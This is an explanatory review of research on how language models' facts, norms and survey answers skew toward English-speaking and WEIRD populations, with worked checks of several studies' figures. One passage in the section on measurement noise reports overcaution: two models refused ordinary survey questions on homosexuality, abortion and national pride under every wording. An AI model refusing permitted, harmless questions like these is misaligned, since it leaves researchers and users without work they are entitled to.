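# WEIRD and English-language skew in what language models know and treat as normal

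## What does it mean to call a language model WEIRD?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, learns to produce text from a vast number of examples. These examples come mostly from writing in English and from people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, which psychologists call WEIRD. Calling a model WEIRD means that its facts, values or command of language match those populations more closely than they match the rest of the world.

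### How a model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train a language model. They first collect and clean text from across the internet. In pre-training, the model predicts pieces of this text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections when the predictions are wrong. Because the model learns facts from the text and nobody enters them by hand, it tends to state correctly what the text mentions often and may get wrong or leave out what the text seldom mentions.

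During post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further on chosen examples, reward answers that score well and penalize answers that score badly. A program can score arithmetic or computer code, but the score for advice about a family quarrel has to come from somebody's preferences or from principles somebody wrote down. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) note in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that companies typically train on predominantly English text and also employ American crowd workers to rate the answers, so a cultural slant could enter at either stage.

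### Where the term comes from

The acronym comes from *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), a critique of research on human behavior by Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan. In leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007, 96 percent of the people studied came from Western industrialized countries, which hold 12 percent of the world's population. Many were psychology students. Researchers had complained about this for decades. *Psychology's WEIRD Problems* (Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs, 2023) quotes a 1946 complaint that the science of human behavior was largely the science of college sophomores. The 2010 paper added a review of comparative experiments, which suggested that these subjects are often unusual, so findings about them may not apply to other people.

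One of its examples is the ultimatum game. A player proposes how to split a sum of real money with a stranger, who can accept or refuse. If the stranger refuses, neither gets anything. Players in industrialized countries typically offer 40 to 50 percent and often refuse offers below about 30 percent. Some researchers interpreted this as an evolved human sense of fairness. Two projects then ran the game and related ones in 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In some of the smallest, people made low offers and nobody refused them. In a variant where the second player cannot refuse, American adults gave nearly twice as much as the Hadza of Tanzania and the Tsimane of Bolivia.

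Attention is another example. When experimenters switched the background behind an object, East Asian participants remembered the object less well than Americans did, which suggests that the East Asian participants had attended more to the whole scene. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* describes at least one newer comparison of the United States and China in which the pattern held up. When shown a picture of a red bike on a lawn, Chinese participants said more about the grass and Americans said more about the bike.

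Researchers disagree about how deep such differences go. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggest that players in different places may interpret an economic game differently. The most famous example in the 2010 paper that introduced the term WEIRD faces a stronger objection. That paper presented the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, as a by-product of growing up among carpentered corners. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, judge this "almost certainly false", partly because the illusion also appears in animals and in people blind from birth.

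Another objection, that the world does not divide into a WEIRD block and a remainder, bears more directly on language models. Henrich and colleagues had warned that their contrasts were "only a rhetorical approach", but other researchers turned the acronym into a scale, scored countries on it and split them into two groups. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), a team that includes all three inventors of the acronym, show the results of this approach in one large replication project in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*. The project put Chile in the same category as Germany and Sweden, and Uruguay in the other. It also assigned participants the culture of the country where the laboratory was, whatever their own background.

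The objection seems right, and it limits what "less WEIRD" can mean for a model. A model could move away from typical American answers toward Japanese ones or toward Ethiopian ones, and these are different changes. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) point out in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* that Japan and Taiwan score high on most of the five traits without being Western. The label still works as a name for the populations that dominate the text, though we can learn very little from it about everybody else.

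### Facts, norms and language

Tests of "culture" in language models measure different things. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) distinguishes tests of culture as knowledge, tests of culture as preference, and tests of how a model handles a social exchange or treats different groups. A low score on one kind of test need not imply a low score on another. It is useful to distinguish skew in the facts a model holds, in the norms it applies, and in how well it works in each language.

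A student might ask a model when a Spanish head of state was born. In an example from *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee et al., 2025), a model answers this type of question incorrectly in both English and Spanish, most likely because it lacks the fact in both languages. A model's factual coverage is skewed when gaps like this are more common for some places than for others.

Gaps in models' knowledge do not always match the WEIRD label. Tanwar and colleagues tested models on wars, leaders, national parks and monuments in nine countries, and some models did better on India, China or Japan than on Germany or Spain. This result calls for some caution because the researchers took their topics from English Wikipedia. A model that knows such facts about India may still not know everyday customs there, such as how a family settles a debt.

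Skew in language, by contrast, affects whether a user can get a fact that the model already has. The model in the same example sometimes answered questions about Spain's parks and monuments correctly in one of the two languages and wrongly in the other. A Hindi speaker would have met this problem often. On multiple-choice questions about the birth years of national leaders, GPT-4, a leading 2023 model, chose the right answer 62 percent of the time in English and 47 percent in Hindi, where blind guessing would score 25 percent.

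*Taarof*, an Iranian system of ritual politeness, provides an everyday example of skew in norms. When a taxi driver says "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride, a passenger who knows the custom insists on paying, while one who doesn't says thank you and gets out. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) wrote 450 such role-play scenarios and tested five models on them, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. Where *taarof* was called for, the models responded appropriately in 34 to 42 percent of cases, compared with 81.8 percent for native Persian speakers and 42.3 percent for non-Iranians. A standard politeness classifier rated about 84 percent of the replies from Llama 3, one of the five models, as polite, but only about 42 percent met Iranian expectations.

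Another result shows why norms need separating from facts. When the researchers put the scenarios in Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent. So the model had learned a good deal about *taarof* but mostly failed to apply it in English, even though the English scenarios were explicitly set in Iran.

Norms in this sense also include what a model treats as ordinary. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o suggested sentence completions to Indian and American participants as they typed. Its most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for a favorite food and Christmas for a favorite festival. It switched to Indian suggestions once the writer had supplied some Indian context. Christmas is a valid answer, but it is a skewed default for a writer in India.

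These results come from older, weaker models, and the language gap on general knowledge is now modest. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports a test of ten frontier models on the same 500 questions in ten languages, where average accuracy ranged only from 89.2 percent in English to 84.4 percent in Korean. Scores for cultural sensitivity varied much more, from 69.5 percent in English to 37.7 percent in Hindi. Korean, last on general knowledge, came second on cultural sensitivity with 59.8 percent. The two abilities tend to rise together (the correlation across all pairings of model and language was 0.84), but language still helped predict cultural scores after accounting for general ability. Better language skill therefore helps, but it leaves a good part of the cultural gap in place.

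### When is a different choice a mistake?

A person whose facts or norms differ from a model's will sometimes choose what the model would advise against. Whether that choice is a mistake depends on the reason for it. Suppose a farmer refuses a seller's new seed, which costs the same as her own and yields more on average.

She may refuse the new seed because she believes it poisons the soil. If it does not, her refusal is a *factual error*, a choice that goes wrong because of a false belief.

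Or she may know the facts and want the bigger harvest, but the seed has felt unlucky to her ever since the seller first called, on the day her cow died, even though she does not believe in luck. This is a *rational error*, a choice that serves her badly given her own beliefs and preferences.

The remaining possibility is that she knows something the seller does not. Suppose the new seed gives 30 sacks in a normal year and 4 in a drought, while hers gives 20 and 14, and drought comes one year in four. The new seed averages 23.5 sacks against 18.5, but her family needs 12 sacks to eat, so it would leave them hungry in drought years. Even without droughts, she may keep the old grain because her village serves it at weddings, which matters more to her than ten extra sacks. Either way, her refusal is an *informed difference*, meaning that it rests on knowledge the observer lacks or values the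 observer does not share.

All three explanations fit what she did, so someone who saw only her refusal could not choose between them. Skew can affect which one a model chooses. A model that knows the average yields but nothing about local rainfall would tend to attribute her refusal to a false belief. One that treats average income as the thing to maximize would tend to find her irrational even if it also knew the rainfall figures.

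In the ultimatum game, for example, people in almost half of the small-scale societies studied grew more willing to refuse an offer as it rose above an even split. According to Henrich and colleagues, researchers investigated at length whether these players had misunderstood the rules, as an outsider might assume on seeing them turn down free money, and found no support for that explanation. This does not establish that the players had good reasons, but it removes the easiest argument for calling them confused.

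### What would an unskewed model match?

Skew has to be measured against a baseline, which could be the prevailing view in the user's country, the average view of humanity, the individual user's own view, or the best available evidence.

Researchers often compare models' answers with public opinion by country, because national surveys provide the data, but the country is a less definite unit than it seems. Rystrøm and colleagues made the comparison at three levels: one country, all speakers of a language, and the whole surveyed world. The choice matters a good deal for Portuguese, because Portugal and Brazil show distinct patterns of values. Countries are also divided within themselves, so the researchers looked at the share of people on each side of an issue. But it is hard to say what copying those shares would mean when a single user asks a single question. If opinion were split 70–30,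 a model that reproduced the split would give the minority's answer three times in ten, while a model that always sided with the majority would never give it.

Using the world average avoids choosing a nation, but the average doesn't describe any particular nation. It doesn't help the passenger in the taxi, who needs to know what this driver expects.

Matching the individual is probably an improvement for questions of taste. But people seldom tell a model where they come from or what they value, and guessing from their language or name brings the national stereotype back in. Matching is also a problem in principle for questions of fact. If the farmer thinks the seed poisons the soil, a model that matches her will agree, whether or not it does.

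The best evidence settles the question about the soil. It cannot say how many sacks of grain a traditional wedding dish is worth.

The conflict between targets also appears in data. Zhou and colleagues gave five models questions from the World Values Survey, which covers values and beliefs internationally, and checked the answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and regional charters from Asia, the Arab world and Africa. The models least aligned with WEIRD countries, BLOOM and Qwen, gave more culturally varied answers and were 2 to 4 percent more likely to contradict a charter. Some models agreed, for instance, that a husband should always know where his wife is. The evidence is thin because three of the five models, including BLOOM and Qwen, also did most of the judging, and because the models differ in too many other ways to establish that lower WEIRD alignment caused the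 contradictions. Still, a model cannot always both reflect local opinion and uphold those charters.

When the question is about people, the evidence itself has the original problem. In a later survey of leading American psychology journals, covering 2014 to 2018, Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs report that 62 percent of samples still came from the United States and another 31 percent from other English-speaking countries and the rest of Europe. A model that accurately reflected the published research on how people make choices would mostly reflect research on Westerners.

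## Whose values do models' survey answers resemble?

Much of the evidence about language models' values comes from comparing their answers to international survey questions with each country's average answers. The method is cheap and covers most of the world, but it treats a model as a survey respondent, even though the model may answer differently when a question is reworded.

### GPT beside 65 nations

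*Which Humans?*, a 2023 paper by Atari, Xue and colleagues, set the pattern for these studies. The team, which included Joseph Henrich, one of the inventors of the term WEIRD, objected that AI researchers kept comparing models with "humans" without specifying which humans they meant. They used the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which ran from mid-2017 to early 2022, mostly as face-to-face interviews, and kept the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. They put the same questions to GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, 1,000 times each, so that GPT's sample would be about as large as a country's. After they cleaned the data, 262 variables remained.

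Across all of these, GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, then to those of a cluster that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away. Uruguay's closeness makes it harder to call GPT's answers WEIRD, because at least one large replication project had classed the country as non-WEIRD.

For each nation, the researchers correlated GPT's answers with the average human answers across all the variables to measure how well GPT reproduced that nation's pattern. They then compared these correlations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 nations. The main result was a correlation of −.70 between the two, meaning that GPT tended to match a nation less well the more culturally distant it was from the United States. A correlation of −1 would be a perfect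 straight-line decline. Squaring −.70 gives 0.49, so cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in how well GPT matches a nation.

The correlation with cultural distance remained when the researchers used ranks and when they allowed for neighboring countries resembling each other. Similarity to GPT also rose with income per head (a correlation of .85), the UN's Human Development Index (.85) and the share of people online (.69). The correlations with income and development are stronger than the one with cultural distance, though they may cover different sets of nations. Because rich countries tend to be culturally close to the United States, the study cannot separate Western culture from wealth, but it gives no reason to think that Western culture matters more.

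The populations whose answers were closest to GPT's were mostly Western, but GPT's answers were not typical of Americans. When the researchers reduced the answers to the 20 dimensions on which they varied most, GPT was an outlier from the human populations on two of them.

The team also tested how GPT groups things, using the triad task, which presents three words, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and asks which two go together. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. People in WEIRD societies more often pair by category, which psychologists call analytic thinking, and people elsewhere more often pair by relationship, which they call holistic thinking. The team ran a set of 20 triads on GPT 1,100 times and compared the results with 31 human populations. GPT was closest to people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. This suggests that the skew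 extends beyond opinions to the way a model groups things. It is weaker evidence than the survey, because the task records only which pair the model names, and nearly all the human groups took it on a website whose visitors may not be typical of their countries.

In the "I am" task, people complete sentences that begin with those two words. WEIRD participants tend to name personal attributes ("I am hard-working"), while others more often name family ties and social roles. Atari and colleagues asked GPT for ten ways an average person might complete the sentence. Its answers leaned toward personal attributes, like those of WEIRD participants. Because the question was about an average person, the result reflects GPT's picture of other people, not of itself. That picture is partly wrong, since most people in the world are not WEIRD.

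### From ten answers to a point on a map

The best-known study of the skew is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024). It placed five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel Cultural Map, a chart on which political scientists arrange countries by their values. The map uses ten survey items, which cover happiness, trust in others, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, national pride, the country's most important goals, and the qualities children should learn at home.

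Answers become a point on the map as follows.

1. The researchers standardize the human answers. From each answer they subtract the survey's average for that question, and they divide the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ. If the average on a ten-point question were 5 and the standard deviation 3, an answer of 8 would become +1. This puts four-point and ten-point questions on the same footing.
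2. A technique called principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of the ten answers that capture as much as possible of the variation among people. The researchers keep two. One runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, gender equality and environmental protection. The other runs from traditional to secular values.
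3. They put the ten questions to the model, with an instruction to answer as "an average human being" and to give only a score or an option.
4. They standardize the model's answers with the *human* averages and standard deviations, and apply the same weights. This gives the model two scores, PC1 and PC2.
5. They rescale both scores to the published map, with x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01.
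6. They repeat this with ten wordings of the instruction, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", and average the points. (GPT-3 got only one wording, because OpenAI withdrew it.)

The straight-line distance between a model's point and a country's point measures how much their answers differ. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden and farthest from Jordan, at 5.14. As a group, the five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and farthest from African and Islamic ones. Telling a model to answer as someone from a named country reduced its distance from that country for most countries.

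All five models leaned clearly toward self-expression, but they differed on the traditional-secular axis. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the global average, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, and GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, with no trend over time.

The map's two axes capture 39 percent of the variation in the human answers, so a model can be placed near Finland without answering as Finns do. The instruction also asked models to answer as an average human being. The survey's average respondent, whose underlying scores are both zero, is plotted at about (0.38, −0.01). A model that followed the instruction accurately would be near that point, so a model's distance from it reflects both the model's own leanings and a mistaken idea of what most people think.

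### Newer models, other surveys and other languages

Later researchers have changed the models, the questions and the language, and most of them still find the tilt.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 144 questions from the World Values Survey in 66 countries and regions. They asked each model for the percentage of answers each option would get, such as 31 percent for option 1 and 4 percent for option 2. They then scored each distribution by how much of it would have to move, and how far, to match a country's real one. A perfect match scores 1. On a four-option question, a model whose whole distribution is one option away from the human one scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

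The survey answers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, were most similar to those from the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and least similar to those from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). China was in the bottom six. The gap between the United States and Egypt is consistent but not enormous, at about a third of a step on a four-option question.

Slovakia and Mongolia unexpectedly came third and fourth, perhaps because their opinions lie near the world average. A country like that will resemble almost any moderate set of answers. Liu and colleagues therefore compared each country's score with the score that the average of all human opinion would get. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the average did, some developed countries better, and most countries worse, including Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia. This comparison improves on a plain ranking because it shows whether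 a model resembles a particular country more closely than the world average does.

The same team checked which period the answers fit. On 75 questions that the survey had repeated since 2005, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the newest wave (2017–2022) best. The team compared periods only for countries that the models fitted about as well as the average of human opinion did, so the result doesn't show whether the models are out of date about other countries.

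Nearly all of these tests were in English, which could itself make the answers more Western. Liu and colleagues found that asking in a country's own language brought the answers closer to that country in over 82 percent of 240 comparisons. The average score rose from 0.812 to 0.837 for China and from 0.841 to 0.861 for Germany. Both gains are modest, and Germany's is nearly as large as China's.

Rystrøm and colleagues found that whether models' answers fit American opinion better than local opinion depends on the language of the prompt. They asked six models to imagine surveying random people on a topic. In Dutch, five models gave answers that fitted American opinion better than Dutch opinion. In Danish this was true of three models, and in Portuguese of none. Even the best matches had correlations of only about 0.4.

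*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) used the survey's own translations to ask GPT-4o-mini how justifiable 13 acts are, from dodging a fare to euthanasia, in each language that interviewers had used in each country. The answers varied by language but still fitted Western countries best. The moral distance between WEIRD countries and the rest was smaller in the model's answers than in the survey, while distances within each group were about the same or slightly larger. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) describes a similar flattening, with models' value profiles for different countries clustered near the middle of the scale.

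The shrinkage came mainly from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the model's answers clustered around Western levels in every language. The paper's results section describes the model's answers as stricter than those of people in non-Western countries, but its discussion implies the reverse. The discussion must be right if the model's answers are at Western levels and Western publics are more accepting.

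On other subjects, "Western" describes the models' answers poorly. GPT-4o-mini condemned tax cheating, bribery and fare dodging more harshly than people almost anywhere. It was generally more permissive than people about political violence, and its answers varied more from country to country than theirs. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the answers depend on how the model interprets "political violence", which could cover a scuffle or an assassination.

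The study with the most recent models is Wightman, Bied and De Bie's *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compared ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They chose the European Social Survey over the World Values Survey partly because researchers have used the latter so often that its questions and published results are probably in the models' training data. They asked each question 20 times in English and compared the model's most common answer with every respondent's. The score for each comparison is 1 minus a fraction, which is the gap between the two answers divided by the number of options.

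The models fitted Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, with a difference of 0.09, or a little under half a step on a five-point question. They also fitted some groups better than others:

- People who felt financially comfortable scored 0.039 higher than those who found it hardest to live on their income. Scores also rose with education, with a jump for people with doctorates.
- Protestants scored 0.051 higher than the lowest-scoring religious groups, Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. More religious people in general scored lower.
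- Women scored slightly higher than men, by 0.01.

Some results don't fit the picture of a well-connected urban elite. People on farms and in the countryside scored higher than people in big cities, and both those who spend the least time online and those who spend the most scored above average.

These traits explain little of the difference between countries. When the researchers reweighted each national sample to have the same mix of education, income, religion and so on, the gaps between countries barely shrank. Country alone accounted for between 7 and 28 percent of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, and country plus 15 personal traits accounted for 28 to 43 percent. Most of the variation between individuals therefore remains unexplained, and a model's average fit to Sweden leaves out a good deal of variation in how well it fits particular Swedes.

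The scores are less useful for ranking the models. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 0.745, but it also tended to choose the midpoint of the scale. On a five-point question, a midpoint answer always scores at least 0.6, while an answer at either end can score as little as 0.2. A model that tends to choose the midpoint will therefore look well aligned with every group. Wightman and colleagues concluded that some groups' habit of giving extreme answers could explain part of the differences between groups, but not the main pattern.

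### How much of the signal is noise?

People's opinions are usually stable from one day to the next, but a model's survey answers can change by chance or with the wording of the prompt or the layout of the options. If these changes are large, the model's exact position on a map of values means little.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured this for the ten questions of the cultural map. They tested twelve models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi–Chinese collaboration. Nine were small models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths), far below the size of leading systems. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

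NSR = (seed noise + prompt noise) / spread between models

All three quantities are standard deviations. Seed noise is how much a model's answer varied when the researchers repeated an identical prompt ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in the output. Prompt noise is how much the answer varied across 30 wordings of the instruction, ten in each of three tones. Tao and colleagues had used the neutral tone. In the friendly tone, the researchers invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and in the combative tone they told it to answer "directly and decisively". The spread between models is how much the models' average answers to that question varied.

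For happiness, rated from 1 to 4, GPT-4o's seed noise was 0.32 and its prompt noise was 0.38, while the spread between models was 0.59. The ratio of its combined noise to that spread is (0.32 + 0.38) / 0.59 = 1.19. A ratio above 1 means that GPT-4o's answer varied more than the models typically differ from each other.

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 (42 percent) of the 117 cases where the researchers could calculate it, and in 14 of them it exceeded 2. GPT-4o was over the threshold on six of the ten questions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, more than half the distance Tao and colleagues had found between GPT-4o and Jordan, but it moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

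Adding the two kinds of noise is a cautious choice, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge. If the two are independent, they are usually combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For GPT-4o on happiness, that gives 0.50 instead of 0.70 and lowers the ratio to 0.84, below the threshold. Some of the 49 cases would also fall below it. But the seed noise for the commercial models is probably underestimated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered no way to vary the seed, so its seed noise was recorded as zero on every question.

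Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 wordings, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, refused the one on national pride, so neither could be placed on the map. These questions are among those that best separate cultures, so the refusals remove the answers the method relies on most.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had earlier raised the same doubt with larger models. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, they gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions with data from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number, neither of which changes a question's meaning. The models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries on a scale from 0 to 1.

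They also found that a few dimensions of culture are a poor guide to the rest. When they grouped countries by one or two of six standard dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance. This was true of both human data and models' answers. The finding counts against any claim that a model is Western because it gave Western answers on a few topics.

Other researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality, after making it choose between saving people from one country and people from another. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries, using one answer scale with a neutral option and one without. GPT-4o again ranked the nationalities when there was no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" every time when there was one. The ranking was therefore largely a result of forcing the model to choose.

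### Can noise explain the Western tilt?

A high noise-to-signal ratio does not settle this, because its denominator is the spread *between models*. Suppose that every model rated homosexuality as 9 or 10 out of 10 for justifiability, and that each wavered between the two. The models would differ by no more than their own wavering, so the ratio would be high. Nobody could tell them apart, yet all of them would be far from a country whose people averaged 2. The ratio tests whether one model differs from another. Whether the whole group sits near the West is a separate matter, and one that Nguyen and Ahmad's own data can help to decide. These are the positions of the ten models they could place, in the neutral tone:

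| Model | Survival (low) to self-expression (high) | Traditional (low) to secular (high) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| *Average of the models* | *2.97* | *0.59* |
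| *Average of the countries* | *0.38* | *−0.01* |

All ten models score above the country average on the self-expression axis. Their mean is 2.6 units above it, with a standard error (the likely error in the mean, given how much the models differ) of about 0.46. Random scatter would almost never produce a gap of more than five standard errors. The models are not fully independent, since three are Qwens and two are GPTs, but the mean is still more than four standard errors above the country average when each family is counted once.

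Tone does not support the objection either. Both the friendly and the combative wording moved the models, on average, further toward self-expression and secular values. Mistral-7B shifted by 2.4 units, but even if it had moved straight toward the country average, it would still have ended up on the self-expression side, at about 1.25.

On the secular axis, by contrast, the models' mean is 0.6 units above the countries', with a standard error of 0.65, so these data show no reliable lean. Tao and colleagues also found their five models scattered on this axis. The robust finding is that, under English prompts, models as a group give answers high in self-expression, and the countries that do the same are mostly English-speaking or Protestant European. This is a narrower claim than "models have Western values". Nguyen and Ahmad reach much the same view, and add that the finding may be partly due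 to asking ten questions in English.

Khan and colleagues' objection is harder to answer because they rightly compared the noise with the differences between countries. The best reply comes from Liu and colleagues, who shuffled the answer options, cut the number of examples in the prompt and changed the examples' percentages, then checked whether the same countries still scored high and low. The correlations between the old and new country scores ranged from 0.966 to 0.998, so a new format may change a model's individual answers while the order of countries stays almost the same. However, Liu and colleagues asked for distributions and did not vary the tone, so their reply may not hold for surveys that take a single answer from the model.

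The evidence is strong enough to say which way the models lean as a group, but not to place a single model, for example by saying that GPT-4o is closer to Finland than to the Netherlands. On homosexuality, GPT-4o gave the maximum score of 10 under every wording that Nguyen and Ahmad tried. A country could average 10 only if every respondent chose it, so GPT-4o's answer is more liberal than the average in even the most liberal country.

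We also don't know how far these findings carry over to ordinary use. Tao and colleagues warn that people's survey answers correlate with their behavior, but we can't assume that models' answers do. Khan and colleagues tried a task closer to real work, in which models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed only in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before it gave a rating substantially changed some of its preferences, most of all between letters with a long-term and a short-term outlook.

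## Does the skew show in the advice people are given?

A model that gives Western answers to a survey might still give a user in Lagos good advice, so researchers have begun to test the advice itself. By default, models' advice favors individual choice, most clearly on marriage. Some models also have nearly the opposite fault and hold people to local customs more strictly than those people hold themselves.

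### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a newly married woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career. Others involve a family pressing for an arranged marriage and an employee who is sure that a manager has made a bad decision. Each dilemma ends with "What should I do?"

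The design separates the language of a prompt from the country the user names. For nine countries, each dilemma came in three versions: in the local language with no country named, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The fourth condition, English with no country named, served as the American baseline. With three models, this gave 840 responses. (The paper counts seven languages but lists nine.)

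Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each response from 1 (strongly collectivist, or putting the group first) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced. Jeripity Venkata averaged the two ratings and subtracted a score for the country's values, taken from the World Values Survey and rescaled to the same 1 to 5 range. A positive gap was meant to show that the advice was more individualist than local values.

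The mean gap was +0.76. It was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. Among countries, Nigeria had the largest gap, at +1.85, and India's was +0.82. Japan's was −0.43, the only negative one. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as hierarchical and group-oriented. The gap also varied by topic. It was +1.85 for the wife's career and +1.78 for the arranged marriage, but −0.26 for challenging a manager.

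Prompt language had small effects that differed by model. When prompts in both languages named the country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4's did not reliably change.

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, found a related difference using 600 questions from an advice forum, 12 languages besides English and eight models. Each model answered either in another language, such as Korean, or in English as a "native Korean speaker". When the models had to pick a course of action, they chose confrontation more often as the English-speaking persona. Won and Hu did not test which version is closer to what Korean speakers would advise, but researchers can't assume that the two are interchangeable.

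### What do the gaps measure?

The negative gap for Japan looks like evidence about how models see the Japanese. However, a gap can change because the advice changes or because the survey score does. The audit's published figures allow the two to be separated:

| Country | Average advice rating | Average survey score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
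| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.16 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

(Some gaps differ in the last digit because of rounding.)

Suppose the models had given every country identical advice, rated 3.8. The gap would be 3.8 − 2.05 = +1.75 for Nigeria and 3.8 − 4.11 = −0.31 for Japan, close to the real results. The actual gaps differ by about 2.29 points, of which 2.06 come from the survey scores and only 0.23 from the advice. Japan's negative gap could therefore arise even if the models did not stereotype Japan.

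The table also contradicts the paper's claim that Nigeria and India have the largest gaps. Russia, China and Brazil (about +0.89) all have larger gaps than India, whose advice was the least individualist.

Nigeria is the clearest example of the problem. Its local-language prompts are in English, so those that name no country are identical to the American ones, and the models had no way to tell the users apart. The judges gave the responses almost the same average rating, 4.17 for Nigeria and 4.23 for the United States, but the gap is +2.12 for Nigeria and +0.65 for the United States. This part of the gap is not evidence of how models represent Nigerians, though one could fairly object that the same advice will not suit both users.

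The advice ratings are better evidence about Japan. When the prompts were in English and named the country, the average rating was 4.40 for Germany, 3.78 for Nigeria, 3.50 for Japan, China and Mexico, and 3.05 for India. The models therefore seemed to treat Japanese users as more group-oriented than German or even Nigerian ones. Part of the difference may come from the judges, who also knew each user's country. Whether this picture of Japan is outdated depends on the survey scores, which have two serious faults.

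The first is the rescaling. The stated formula is

score = 1 + 4 × (country average − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

where the minimum and maximum are supposed to be the ends of the question's answer scale. One of the questions asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing (1), something people don't mind (2) or a bad thing (3). In the World Values Survey (2023) file for Japan, 25 people chose the first answer, 226 the second and 1,091 the third, which averages 2.79. The formula gives 1 + 4 × 1.79 / 2, or about 4.6, but the audit gives Japan 5.00, a score it could earn only if everyone had chosen "bad thing". The likeliest explanation is that the minimum and maximum were the lowest and highest country averages. That would stretch the differences between countries, however small, over the whole scale. A 4 on that scale doesn't mean the same as a 4 from a judge, so subtracting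 one from the other has no clear meaning.

The second fault is worse, because four of the five survey questions do not match the audit's labels. The "divorce" question, which supplies the local values for both marriage dilemmas, is about respect for authority. The "authority" question, used for the dilemma about the manager, is about confidence in the government, according to the World Values Survey (2024). The "gender" question, used for the dilemma about the wife's career, is about confidence in universities, according to the World Values Survey file for Germany. The "obedience" question is about whether men make better business executives than women, according to the file for the United States. The scores fit the real questions better than the labels. For example, Germany's "divorce" score is 2.35, slightly below India's 2.39, which would be very odd if the question were about divorce.

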